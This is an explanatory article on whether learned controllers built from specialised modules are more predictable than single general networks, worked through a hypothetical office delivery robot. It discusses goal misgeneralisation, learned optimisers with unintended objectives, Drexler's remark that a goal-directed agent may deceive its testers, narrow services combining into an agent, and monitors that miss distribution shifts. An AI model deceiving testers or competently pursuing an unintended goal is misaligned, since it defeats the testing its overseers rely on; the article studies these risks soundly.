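# Specialised and general components in learned controllers, and how predictable their behaviour is

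## What specialised and general parts are, and what it means to predict a controller

A controller is any system that turns observations, and sometimes a memory of earlier ones, into actions. Examples include thermostats, aircraft autopilots, the software of driverless cars and language models that operate computers for users. A learned controller acquires its mapping from observations to actions through training. Engineers choose a neural network, a set of practice situations and a way to score performance, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical weights until the score is high enough. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so it is hard to predict how the controller will act in situations that training did not include.

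Designers have disagreed for decades over what such a system should consist of. In the 1980s the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of expert agents, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for robots run by a hierarchy of agents, each with its own sub-task. During the same years, connectionists favoured networks that spread every function over many simple units. Kvalsund and Lepperød (2025), in *The Generalist Brain Module*, describe the history of both approaches and count deep learning as a continuation of connectionism.

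The choice between specialised and general parts affects safety as well as performance. A part with one narrow job seems easier to test and predict than a network that does everything, but narrow parts may cope badly with situations that none of their jobs covers. Whether either impression is right depends a good deal on how we define "part", "job" and "predict".

### One robot, built twice

A robot that delivers parcels in an office building, for example, also has to keep its battery charged. The two tasks compete, because making deliveries drains the battery and going to the charger delays them.

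One team builds the robot's controller from two modules. A module is a part of a controller that is densely connected inside and exchanges little information with the rest. Both modules turn camera images into wheel commands, but the carrying module also uses a list of addresses, and the charging module also uses the battery reading. The robot also needs arbitration, a rule or learned router that determines which module acts or how their outputs are combined. This robot uses a one-line rule under which the charging module drives when the charge is below 20 per cent and the carrying module drives otherwise.

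A second team trains a single-network controller, which has no imposed division into modules (papers usually call this monolithic). It takes in images, addresses and the battery reading, and outputs wheel commands. It does not contain the 20 per cent line. Training might produce something close to that line, a drift towards the charger that sets in gradually, or behaviour that depends on the charge, the hour and the number of parcels on board together. To find out which, an engineer has to run the robot and watch it, or examine the network.

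Arbitration can come out of training too. Staples (2026), in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning*, simulated an agent that has to reach food, steer round obstacles and escape a predator, needs that compete much as parcels and charge do. Four local controllers, named stabilise, avoid, approach and explore, each propose a movement aⱼ at every step, together with a priority pⱼ. An arbiter turns the priorities into weights,

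αⱼ = exp(pⱼ) / Σₖ exp(pₖ),

which are all positive and add up to one, and the agent's movement follows from the weighted average Σⱼ αⱼaⱼ. When one weight is close to one, the arbiter works like a switch. When two are close to a half it blends, and a blend of two good proposals need not be good: half of "pass the pillar on the left" plus half of "pass it on the right" is a course into the pillar. Staples's training objective includes a term that favours concentrated weights. Other designs blend on purpose, such as the simulated two-armed body of Li, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Communication in modular robotic motor control*, where two modules both contribute to all twelve muscle commands.

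### How separate, and how broad

Modularity and generality are separate properties of a controller, though people often treat them as opposites. In classifying theories of the brain, Kvalsund and Lepperød distinguish how separate the parts are from how wide a range of work each part does. A specialised component contributes to one task or a narrow range of situations, while a general component contributes to many. A route planner is general, as is a shared representation (an internal encoding of the surroundings that several tasks use). Either kind of component can be a distinct module or be spread throughout a network.

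| | Narrow job | Broad job |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate from the rest** | The charging module of the two-module robot | One leg controller, copied to every leg of a walking robot |
| **Woven into the rest** | Scattered units in the single network that matter only for docking at the charger | The single network's encoding of the building, on which deliveries and charging both depend |

A leg controller can be both modular and general. Engineers train one small network and put an identical copy in each leg. Each copy is a module, with its own sensors and few links to the others, but it has been trained to do the work of any leg. Copying also reduces the number of parameters that training has to set. In Kvalsund and Lepperød's example, nine copies of a nine-parameter module need only nine parameters, instead of the 81 needed for nine separate modules. Identical deterministic modules produce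 identical outputs from identical inputs, so the copies need different inputs for a front leg to reach while a hind leg pushes. Roboticists have used repeated modules of this kind to control bodies of several shapes.

When tasks share a general component, learning one can help or harm the others. Suppose the delivery robot uses one learned map of the building both to deliver parcels and to find its charger. Practice at delivering parcels improves the map, so the robot also finds its charger sooner. This is transfer, improvement on one task through learning on another. But more practice with parcels may also change the map's weights in a way that suits long corridors and makes the last half metre of docking worse. This is interference, the disturbance of one task by another through a component they share. Kvalsund and Lepperød use an older name, the "debugging" problem, for the difficulty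 that once two functions depend on the same parameters, a change that helps one seems bound to degrade the other. They also observe that the brain reuses its regions across many functions and does not seem to suffer greatly for it, so the argument alone does not establish how severe the problem is.

Many designs mix specialised and general parts. The names of Staples's four local controllers suggest narrow jobs, but one recurrent command centre feeds all four, so a fault there could affect them all.

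### Wiring, function and ablation

The parts of a network can be separate in their wiring (structural modularity) or in what they do (functional specialisation). Functional specialisation can be seen from what the network fails to do when one part is missing.

Wiring is the easier of the two to measure. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, use a standard quantity from network theory, Q, which compares the connections that fall inside modules with the number that chance would put there. For two equal modules with every internal connection present, and a fraction p of the possible connections between them,

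Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p)).

Q is at its maximum of 0.5 when there are no cross-connections between the modules. It falls to about 0.41 when one in ten of the possible cross-connections is present, and to 0 when all of them are present (p = 1) and the modules have merged.

There is no agreed formula for functional modularity. Béna and Goodman start from criteria that go back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A module should do part of a larger job, respond only to certain kinds of input, have restricted access to information outside itself, and be separately modifiable, so that damage to it leaves the others working. Separate modifiability can be tested directly by ablation, which means switching off a component to see what the system can no longer do.

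If engineers turn off the charging module in the two-module robot, the robot still delivers parcels until its battery runs out. If they turn off the carrying module instead, it stays charged but delivers nothing. Each removal takes away one ability and leaves the other, so the division of function matches the wiring. If turning off the charging module had also made deliveries fail, for example because the carrying module relied on the charging module's position estimate, the diagram would have been a poor guide to what each module does. The single network has no separate modules to remove, so engineers have to silence groups of units and record the effect. They may find that every group matters to both tasks, or that one scattered group matters only to docking.

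A single number can summarise such results. In an earlier paper, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) take a module's score on its own sub-task minus its score on the other module's sub-task, and divide by the sum of the two. The same formula can be applied to ablation. If removing a module lowers charging success by 60 percentage points and delivery success by 20, the index is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20) = 0.5, where 1 would mean complete specialisation. Béna and Goodman point out that a module scores 0 whether it does both sub-tasks perfectly or equally badly, so the raw figures are needed to distinguish a general component from a nearly useless one. Ablation can also miss a part's contribution if a backup elsewhere in the controller compensates for its removal, and single lesions have misled brain researchers about causation.

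A designer can fix how a network is wired but can only encourage its parts to take on particular functions. Béna and Goodman's small networks, for example, could have strongly separated wiring and only weakly separated functions. Specialisation can also arise without designed boundaries. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026), groups of neurons compete for inputs during training, and their activity comes to track particular classes of input with little loss of accuracy. General components may also appear without being designed. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, point out that a single network could learn to represent outcomes, predictions and plans implicitly in its weights and activations. Such a network would contain a planner that its designer did not specify.

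The structure of Staples's agent is partly imposed and partly emergent. The designer named the four local controllers, but training determined what they do. By the end of training, the entropy of the arbitration weights, a measure of their spread, was 0.046, compared with about 1.39 if all four controllers shared control equally. So one controller holds nearly all the authority at any moment. This doesn't establish that "avoid" takes over near obstacles, because the entropy would be just as low if one controller drove the agent everywhere. Staples reports no ablation that would distinguish these cases, and suggests penalties for lopsided use of the controllers as future work.

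### What there is to predict

People may call a robot predictable because they can foresee its next action, the outcome of its task, or the limits of its failures. A controller can be predictable in one of these ways but not in the others.

A controller's next action is usually the hardest thing to predict. Anyone who has read the two-module robot's rule knows that at 19 per cent charge it hands control to its charging module. But they can't tell from the rule how the wheels will then move, because that depends on a learned network that may be as opaque as the other team's.

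Outcomes can be easier to predict than individual actions. A robot may choose unpredictably between the lift and the ramp and still deliver every parcel to the right desk by noon. Conversely, a robot that always turns left at a blocked corridor is easy to predict step by step, but its position in ten minutes depends on who is standing in the corridors.

Limits on behaviour can be predicted with the least knowledge of the controller. A governor that caps the motors at walking pace works whatever the network upstream commands. In Staples's simulator, the turn command passes through a squashing function that keeps the heading from changing by more than 0.15 in one step, and this limit applies to both the modular controller and the single networks. Many useful limits are similarly independent of the learned parts. Internal structure helps where it restricts what a fault can affect. If the charging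 module has no connection to the latch of the parcel locker, it cannot open the locker and drop a parcel on the way to the charger, however badly it drives.

### Failing somewhere new

Most worries about prediction concern distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. For example, the delivery robot learns on one floor, and then its owners send it to another.

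On the new floor, the robot may spin its wheels on thick carpet and stop. This is a capability failure, which means incompetent behaviour after a distribution shift. Or suppose the charger always stood at the east end of the corridor during training, but stands at the west end on the new floor. The robot steers neatly round people and furniture to the east end and waits there while its battery runs down. This is goal misgeneralisation, which means competent pursuit of an unintended objective after a distribution shift.

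Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced the pattern in simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In one game, the agent had to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the experimenters put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles to the end of the level but mostly ignored the coin. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. In another game, the agent earned its reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained where keys were scarce. Where keys were plentiful, it routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, even though the surplus keys were worthless.

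Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path through the new environment. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward, and the other as a device that runs a fixed policy with no goal. The failure counts as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little of the intended reward and the goal-seeking explanation makes its path more probable on average. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. By that standard, the robot at the east wall qualifies only if it could have driven west and docked.

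General components make this distinction matter in practice. Ngo and colleagues consider a controller that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of each action and one that scores those results. A better predictor should make capability failures rarer, but if the scoring part has a systematic bias, it also makes the controller more effective at reaching the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may for this reason be more dangerous than capability failure, because a capable agent with the wrong objective can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one causes accidents.

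### Errors that repeat and errors that do not

Failures also differ in whether they happen again under the same conditions. To measure this, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, borrow a decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the system's average behaviour and the correct one, and variance is the scatter of repeated runs around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter,

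incoherence = variance / error,

where both quantities are sums over all the tasks in question. It is 0 when every error is consistent and 1 when none is.

Suppose a task can only succeed, which scores 1, or fail, which scores 0, and let q be the probability of failure. The average score is then 1 − q, which is q below the target of 1, so the squared bias is q². The variance is q(1 − q). The squared bias and the variance add up to q, the failure rate.

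Two hypothetical delivery robots, run by controllers A and B, have the same five tasks, four deliveries and one docking. Controller A completes every delivery but always fails to dock. Controller B fails at each task one time in five. The table gives averages over the five tasks.

| | Failure rate, task by task | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Controller A** | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
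| **Controller B** | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

A and B have the same error rate, but only A's failures can be listed in advance. A's owner plugs it in by hand every evening and has no other trouble. B's owner knows how often it fails but not when. If B's failures are independent, about 33 per cent of five-task rounds will have no failures, 41 per cent will have exactly one, and 26 per cent will have two or more.

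B has the advantage that a second attempt usually works. It fails twice in a row only 4 per cent of the time, whereas A will fail to dock however often it tries. Hägele and colleagues found the same asymmetry when they averaged several answers from a language model. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change. They note that averaging is often impractical for actions in the world, which are hard to undo. A controller whose parcel has fallen down a stairwell, for example, cannot retry the delivery.

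A robot can have high incoherence and still be reliable. For a single pass-or-fail task, incoherence is 1 − q, so a robot that misses its dock once in a thousand tries has an incoherence of 0.999. Hägele and colleagues treat failures dominated by bias as systematic misalignment, the consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, but A's trouble with docking could equally be a consistent lack of skill, and the measure has the same value in both cases.

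Whether failures count as variance or bias also depends on what counts as the same task. Suppose that B fails whenever the corridor is crowded, which happens one time in five. If the task is listed only as "deliver to room 12", the failures look random and count as variance. They count as bias once crowded and empty corridors are listed separately, because B always fails in the crowded ones, even though the controller itself has not changed.

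The runs here are repeated runs of one trained controller. Papers on modular controllers often report a different quantity, the scatter between separately trained copies. Over six training runs, Staples's modular agent had a better mean return than a single recurrent network of similar size (−2,799 against −3,778, where closer to zero is better) but a wider spread between runs (standard deviation 964 against 628). In a smaller experiment with three runs, the modular agent had the narrower spread, so neither comparison is strong evidence. Even a firm result would show only how far one trained copy may differ from the next, which is of little use for judging whether a particular robot will behave the same way each time.

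Another way to split the error uses the most common outcome instead of the average. By this method B has no bias, because its most common outcome on every task is success. Variance then adds to the error on tasks where the most common outcome is right and subtracts from it where that outcome is wrong. Over many tasks, total bias and total variance no longer add up to the total error, and Hägele and colleagues do not compute incoherence this way. For programming tasks, they use a calculation close to the one above. They record which of a task's tests the model's code passes and measure the squared distance from a perfect record.

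None of these versions measures how bad a failure is, so a late parcel and a collision on the stairs both score 0. Two robots with the same error and incoherence can therefore differ widely in the worst thing they can do. Finding that worst case requires looking at the limits on the machine.

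## Arguments for and against building from specialised parts

Engineers can't try a delivery robot in every building it might enter, so they would like to try its parts and work out from those what the whole robot will do. The case for specialised parts is largely a case that this can work. It has four premises:

1. Engineers can test a narrow part over its whole input range.
2. When a narrow part fails, the damage stays within its function.
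3. Joining tested parts preserves what the tests established.
4. A general part can end up working in situations, and towards ends, that nobody tested.

These premises come from different fields, and the people who proposed them did not all have the same conclusion in mind.

### Where the premises come from

The premise about joining is the oldest and comes from a general theory of complex systems. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside its subsystems are much stronger than those between them. His example is a building with good insulation between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. The cubicles in any one room reach almost the same temperature within hours, while the rooms may differ for days. Each subsystem therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the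 long run responds to them only through an aggregate, such as their average temperature.

How long two rooms can be treated as separate depends on how quickly heat passes through the wall between them. Suppose two equal rooms start 10 degrees apart, and each minute the warmer room cools, and the cooler one warms, by 1 per cent of the remaining difference. A prediction that ignores this heat flow will be wrong about the cooler room by half a degree after five minutes and by 4.6 degrees after two hours. Similarly, ignoring the interactions between a controller's parts can be good enough for predicting a robot's next turn but useless for predicting what it will do over an afternoon.

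Simon admitted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny minority of the systems one could imagine, though they are common in nature. He explained why they are common with a parable about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. An interruption makes any unfinished assembly fall apart, but one watchmaker builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses little work. Simon estimated that if the chance of interruption were 1 per cent at each part, the other watchmaker would take about four thousand times as long per watch. The parable gives more reason to expect separable parts in things that evolved or grew by stages than in a trained network, because training usually adjusts all the weights together and does not need finished pieces to build on.

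The premises about testing and containment draw on an idea from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he described perceptual systems as encapsulated, meaning that they work from their own restricted information and a person's other beliefs cannot alter their output. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, even after the viewer has measured them. An encapsulated part is easier to test because only a few inputs can affect it. But Fodor did not think reasoning and planning were encapsulated, because almost any fact may bear on what a person should believe or do.

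In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applied similar ideas to advanced AI. Instead of one all-purpose agent, Drexler proposed thinking of it as a large and growing stock of services, each performing some task, such as developing new services. Developers could test a vision system or a motion planner separately and reuse the stable version elsewhere. Drexler also gives a reason for separate testing that did not apply to older engineering. A component embedded in a goal-directed agent may do well in tests because the agent has an incentive to deceive the testers. The services have narrow tasks but can have broad knowledge. For example, a system that only translates might still need a great deal of knowledge about the world.

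*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (2025) draws on software engineering and computer security. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine measure a system's generality by the number of tasks that outside users can ask it to perform, so a very complicated system can still count as specialised. Once developers have defined what a module is for, they can stress-test it separately, sometimes prove it correct, and give it only the access it needs, which security engineers call least privilege. Least privilege is the most concrete form of the containment premise, since a faulty or hacked module can directly use only the permissions it has.

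The premise about untested use rests partly on how people behave, since they will use a general part wherever it seems to fit, and partly on how training works. In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued that a broad range of tasks favours learned optimisers, which are networks that themselves search for actions that score well on some internal objective. They reasoned that, with so many tasks, training has too little capacity to shape the right behaviour for each situation separately.

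As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose training has 1,000 units of effort. It can divide them equally among the situations to shape behaviour directly, or first use 100 on a planner that adds the equivalent of 5 units in every situation, then divide the remaining 900. With ten situations, direct shaping gives 100 units each and the planner gives 90 + 5 = 95, so direct shaping is better. With a thousand situations, direct shaping gives 1 unit each and the planner gives 0.9 + 5 = 5.9. The two are equal at 20 situations.

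This calculation doesn't guarantee that the planner's objective is the one the designers wanted. The objective only has to produce good behaviour in training, so goal misgeneralisation is still possible. The calculation also doesn't establish how strong the pressure towards planners is in practice. To find out, researchers have had to look for planners inside trained networks.

### How much of a narrow part engineers can test

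A part with a narrow job can still have an enormous range of inputs. The delivery robot's battery reading, rounded to whole percentages, has 101 possible values, and an engineer could quickly test them all. Its docking module also has a narrow job, but it works from camera images. Even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

Engineers have to estimate the failure rate of a part like this by sampling. If they run 3,000 independent trials under the robot's normal working conditions and see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. This bound applies only to the conditions they sampled from, so it gives no assurance after a distribution shift.

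El-Mhamdi and colleagues offer SHA-256 as a model of what specialisation can achieve. This function turns a file of almost any length into a short fingerprint, and much of the world's software relies on it. Nobody has tried all its inputs, but people trust it because it has an exact definition and has been studied for many years by people trying to break it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that learned systems rarely have such definitions. Some tasks may need specifications longer than a million lines of code, and for others, such as moderating online posts, people disagree about the right answer.

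The premise that specialised parts are easier to test is sound for parts with few inputs or an exact specification, but much weaker for learned perception. A narrow job probably helps testers most by making failure easier to define.

### What joining does to the number of tests

Suppose the delivery robot has six parts, one each for finding its position, detecting obstacles, planning routes, calling lifts, docking and operating the parcel locker. If each part has ten modes of operation and one test per mode is enough, the number of tests depends on how much the parts affect one another.

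| What can affect the result | Calculation | Tests | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each part's mode alone | 6 × 10 | 60 | 1 hour |
| The modes of any two parts | 15 × 10² | 1,500 | 25 hours |
| The modes of any three parts | 20 × 10³ | 20,000 | 2 weeks |
| The modes of all six parts | 10⁶ | 1,000,000 | Nearly 2 years |

Careful scheduling can reduce the middle figures. Each run of the complete robot puts all six parts into some mode, so it covers 15 pairs of parts at once. Testers would need at least a hundred runs to cover every pair, because any two parts have a hundred combinations of modes, but they might not need many more. Scheduling can't reduce the million runs needed to test every full combination, because each run covers only one.

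Simon gives a more extreme example of the same arithmetic. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. The click helps because it shows that one dial is correct regardless of how the other nine are set. A test of one module is useful in the same way if its result holds whatever the other modules do.

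The two-module robot, which switches between carrying and charging at 20 per cent charge, can fail even if each module passes every test of its own job. When the charge falls to 19 per cent, the robot goes to the charger. Once the battery reaches 20 per cent, control switches to the carrying module, which sets off with a parcel. Within a few metres the charge drops below 20 per cent again and the robot turns back, and it can repeat this cycle for the rest of the day.

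Engineers can fix the shuttling by having the robot charge to 90 per cent before it leaves. But neither module was faulty, and testing each one separately would not have exposed the problem. If each of six parts fails in fewer than one case in a thousand, and the robot can fail only when some part does, then the robot fails in fewer than six cases in a thousand, even if the parts tend to fail together. That limit doesn't apply to the shuttling robot, because it failed when neither module had.

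The two modules in this example are connected through the battery, even if they exchange no signals. Simon met a similar difficulty when he applied his theory to economies. Most industries depend strongly on only a few others, but household consumption is tied to nearly all of them, so he had to loosen his definition. A shared map or battery can link the modules of a controller in the same way.

Specialised parts can fail together if they share an origin. Developers now often make specialised systems by adapting copies of one general model, and the copies may inherit its flaws. Two obstacle detectors that each miss one obstacle in a hundred will both miss the same obstacle about once in 10,000 if their errors are independent, but may do so once in a hundred if they have the same blind spot.

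### Accidents without a broken part

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow based a theory of accidents on unexpected interactions. He classified technologies by whether their parts interact in simple sequences or in complex ways that operators can't easily see, and by how tightly the parts are coupled. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance in one part quickly affects the next and leaves little time to intervene. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, so a problem in one department can usually wait. A dam is tightly coupled, but its interactions are fairly simple. Perrow thought that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling, such as nuclear power stations, would have serious accidents as a normal consequence of their design, even if each component was reasonably good.

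His theory supports using specialised parts where the boundaries between them actually remove interactions. But it also implies that every extra module, including a safety device, adds connections that someone has to get right. Replacing the modules with one network moves the interactions inside the network, where they aren't labelled on any diagram.

Coupling matters for controllers in either case. An office robot with conflicting commands can usually stop and wait for a person, but an aircraft just after take-off can't. A modular controller's good safety record may therefore be partly due to slack in its surroundings. Perrow worked largely from case histories of failures, which are good for showing how interactions cause accidents but can't give an accident rate for well-separated systems. Accident reports on driverless cars and automated aircraft are more direct evidence about controllers.

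The containment premise has a related weakness. Even a module with few permissions can do harm if other parts act on its output without checking it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a language model that writes e-mail replies. If those replies are sent unchecked, an attacker can use the model to spread a self-copying message, even though it has access only to text. Containment also limits the kind of damage but not necessarily its size. For example, a failure confined to a lorry's brakes can still cause a serious crash.

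### Choosing which part should act

Some critics of modular designs accept that narrow parts can be predictable, but think the difficult judgement reappears in the arbiter. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, writes a modular model as

f(x) = g(r(x)),

where x is the input, the routing function r determines which modules are active, and g combines their outputs. Each module may use only a small part of x. But the router needs enough of x to tell which module is appropriate. Whether the robot should finish a delivery on 19 per cent charge could depend on the queue at the charger, what is in the parcel and when the building closes. A router that weighs all this is a general component, and Fodor's doubt about encapsulated planning applies to it directly.

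Defenders can reply that a router with a broad input may still have very few possible outputs. If it must choose one of six modules, it can do only six things, however strange the situation. Engineers can then try to make each module safe to run at the wrong time, so that a bad choice by the router only wastes time. For example, the docking module could stop when it sees no dock.

This is a good reply for an office robot, but it requires every module to have a safe way of doing nothing useful. It also requires hard routing, in which each module is either on or off. Salatiello points out that developers can't train hard routing end to end with ordinary gradient methods, but can train soft routing that way, which mixes the modules in varying proportions. Soft routing is therefore easier to train, but it lacks the short list of possible outputs that made the router predictable.

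Salatiello also describes a mixed arrangement, in which fast reactive modules handle most situations and a learning module that uses more resources is used only when they fail. General judgement is then needed less often, but the controller still needs a way to detect when its reactive modules are failing.

### Noticing that the context is wrong

Encapsulation keeps irrelevant information out of a module, but it sometimes keeps out relevant information too. A docking module with no connection to the smoke alarm will drive the robot to its charger even during an evacuation. People who see the Müller-Lyer illusion can at least trust a ruler over how the lines look, because another part of the mind has access to both the appearance and the measurement.

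El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that a part that fits one setting very closely may not work in any other. They call this hypertelia, a biologists' term for organs that have grown beyond their usefulness, such as antlers too heavy for the deer. They also ask who, or what algorithm, should decide each part's speciality, since automation could divide the work more finely than people can check.

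One remedy is a monitor that stops the robot when its inputs look unlike those in training. The monitor can flag a burning corridor as unusual without recognising the fire. It will also raise false alarms. If it flags 1 per cent of ordinary minutes, a robot that works ten hours a day will stop unnecessarily about six times a day. It may also miss a change in which every image looks familiar, as in the earlier example of the relocated charger, where the robot sees ordinary walls and floors all the way to the wrong end.

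General components can fail here as well. In the coin game of Langosco and colleagues, the agent mostly ignored the coin even though it was on the screen. Access to the context helps only if training rewards the controller for using it.

### Narrow parts that add up to an agent

A set of services might together behave like the single agent that the design was meant to avoid. Suppose a company connects three services in a loop, where one proposes changes to its shop, another predicts how each change would affect sales, and a third carries out the change with the best forecast. None of the three is much of an agent by itself, but together they search for ways to raise sales, possibly including some that nobody at the company considered.

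Drexler accepts that coupled services could develop unintended, agent-like behaviour, and writes that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. But he argues that developers of a system with stable, visible components can study which arrangements cause trouble and avoid them, which he considers more tractable than trying to confine a self-modifying agent that may be working against them. Developers can also have independently built systems check one another.

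That reply is plausible as long as people can see the connections and choose to restrict them. It is weaker if the services can send each other any message they like, because those messages could include plans. Independent checking also loses much of its value if all the checkers are copies of one general model. Drexler's comparison rests on engineering experience, and he reports no trial of it on the kind of systems he has in mind.

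### Better learning and commercial pressure

Salatiello argues for modules suited to particular problems by citing the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no learning method beats the others on average over all possible problems. However, that average includes problems with no regularities. Real problems have a lot in common, and a general method can do well by exploiting that.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves present a theorem that favours generality, Stein's paradox. Suppose a statistician measures six unrelated quantities once each, with normally distributed errors of variance 1. Using each measurement as the estimate gives an expected total squared error of 6. A combined method that pulls all six estimates towards a common point has a lower expected total, whatever the true values are. If all six true values lie at that point, the expected total is 2.

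The guarantee covers only the total error, so the estimate of one unusual quantity can get worse while the total improves. Even here, then, a shared method can help on average and harm a particular task. El-Mhamdi and colleagues have other reservations about the theorem because it ignores how much computation is needed and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from. An attacker who corrupts one source can affect everything learned from the pooled data. Other theorists have derived limits on how many tasks a network can perform at once when the tasks share parts.

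Commercial pressure may influence the choice between specialised and general systems more than any theorem does. Suppose training fifty specialised systems from scratch costs 100 units each, or 5,000 in total. Training one general model for 1,000 and adapting it fifty times for 5 each would cost 1,250. Writing before companies routinely adapted large general models to particular jobs, Drexler thought the practical incentives for building general agents were surprisingly weak, since customers pay for services and no single service needs every ability. He still expected people to build general agents unless someone actively prevented it, because so many want to.

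Defenders of specialisation can answer that a general model may be expensive to run, so companies have a reason to shrink it to fit a particular job once they have adapted it. They can also say that commercial success is not evidence of predictability. Both points seem right, and together they make a mixed outcome likely, in which companies build narrow products from general models. Such products might keep the advantages of least privilege but lose some of the independence between parts that makes it easier to test each part separately.

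### Predicting outcomes instead of moves

Observers can sometimes predict what a competent system will achieve from its goal, without examining its parts. A spectator at a chess match between a grandmaster and a beginner can be almost certain that the grandmaster will win, even without being able to predict the grandmaster's next move. Anyone who could reliably predict those moves would play about as well as the grandmaster.

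Chess ratings put a number on this. In the usual formula, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula contains nothing about openings or tactics.

A general planner might be predictable in the same way, even in a building new to it. A controller made of narrow parts might follow its rules exactly and stop at the first revolving door. Its engineers could have predicted the stop if they had thought of revolving doors, but the parcel would still not be delivered.

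Forecasts of this kind depend on knowing the goal. Chess players try to win, but after goal misgeneralisation a controller pursues a different goal, and the more skilled it is, the more reliably the observer's forecast is wrong. Forecasts also depend on the skill carrying over to the new setting. The chess rating formula, for example, works only if the next game is also chess.

Someone can also predict what a controller will achieve without knowing how it will do so. This is harmless when a grandmaster sacrifices a queen to win, because the rules of chess already exclude every move that spectators would object to. An office has no such complete set of rules, so a robot that always delivers on time may do so by wedging open the fire doors. Predicting behaviour by its outcome therefore works best when there are also firm limits on what the controller may do.

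### What each side would have to observe

Much of the disagreement is about quantities that experimenters can measure. The table lists results that should count for or against building from specialised parts.

| Question | Result favouring specialised parts | Result favouring general parts |
|---|---|---|
| Do tests of parts predict the whole? | Nearly every failure involves a part that broke its specification or left its tested range | Many failures happen while every part works as specified |
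| Does damage stay local? | Ablating a module harms its own task and little else | Ablating a module also harms tasks assigned to others |
| What happens after a distribution shift? | Modular controllers fail less often, or stop safely more often | Single networks reach the intended outcome more often, without worse accidents |
| What does broader training do to goals? | Unintended objectives become more common or more harmful | Unintended objectives become rarer |

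In the coin game, a little variety in the coin's position during training greatly reduced the failure. This is limited evidence in favour of broader training, since it comes from one simple game in which the experimenters knew what to vary. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with much broader tasks, where nobody could list everything that should be varied.

For a fair comparison, the controllers should also have similar numbers of parameters and the same training experience, with the arbiter's parameters and training counted as part of the modular design. Average scores will not be enough, because a controller's average can improve while its rare failures become worse or harder to foresee. Experimenters would need to write down their predictions before the trial, including the failures they expect, and then count the failures that nobody had listed.

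## Mathematical results on shared parts, and tests in people

The two-module robot that shuttled between its charger and its deliveries failed even though neither module was faulty. Mathematicians, physicists and psychologists have analysed a related failure in networks that learn many tasks and then have to do several at once. They started by asking why people can walk and talk at the same time but can't do two long sums at the same time. Their explanation is that the two sums compete for the same parts of the brain. If that is right, the same limit should apply to any network whose tasks share parts.

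### Tasks as links between inputs and outputs

*A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Multitasking* (Alon, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) and *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri, Musslick and colleagues, 2017) both model a task as a link from one input space to one output space. An input space is one kind of information, such as ink colour, and an output space is one kind of response, such as speaking. Naming the ink colour and reading the word aloud are two tasks that share an output, which helps to explain why people are slow to name the colour when the word "red" appears in green ink.

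Two tasks conflict if they share an input or an output. They also conflict if a third task, already learned, links the input of one to the output of the other. The network's capacity is the size of the largest set of its tasks in which no two conflict.

Suppose the delivery robot has learned to steer by camera and to answer questions, and its owners then teach it to obey spoken directions.

| Task | Input | Output |
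|---|---|---|
| **a**: steer round obstacles | Camera (I1) | Wheels (O1) |
| **c**: answer questions | Microphone (I2) | Loudspeaker (O2) |
| **b**: obey spoken directions | Microphone (I2) | Wheels (O1) |

Before the robot learns task b, tasks a and c have nothing in common, so it can do both at once and its capacity is two. Learning b reduces its capacity to one, because a and b both need the wheels, b and c both need the encoding of speech, and b links the input of c to the output of a.

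The last of these conflicts is surprising. Suppose somebody asks "Is there any cake left?" while the robot is passing a pillar. The robot has to encode the speech to answer, and it has to keep its wheels responsive to pass the pillar. This activates both ends of the link from speech to wheels, so the word "left" pushes the robot to the left, although nobody asked it to do task b. Engineers who tested a and c together before the lesson would have found no fault, but that result no longer holds after the lesson, even if the robot still does a and c perfectly well one at a time.

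The conflict occurs because two tasks share an internal encoding, and sharing a microphone alone would not cause it. If the robot had learned b with a separate encoding of speech that stayed inactive while it answered questions, a and c would still be compatible. Links that meet at one input in the model therefore represent tasks that use the same general component.

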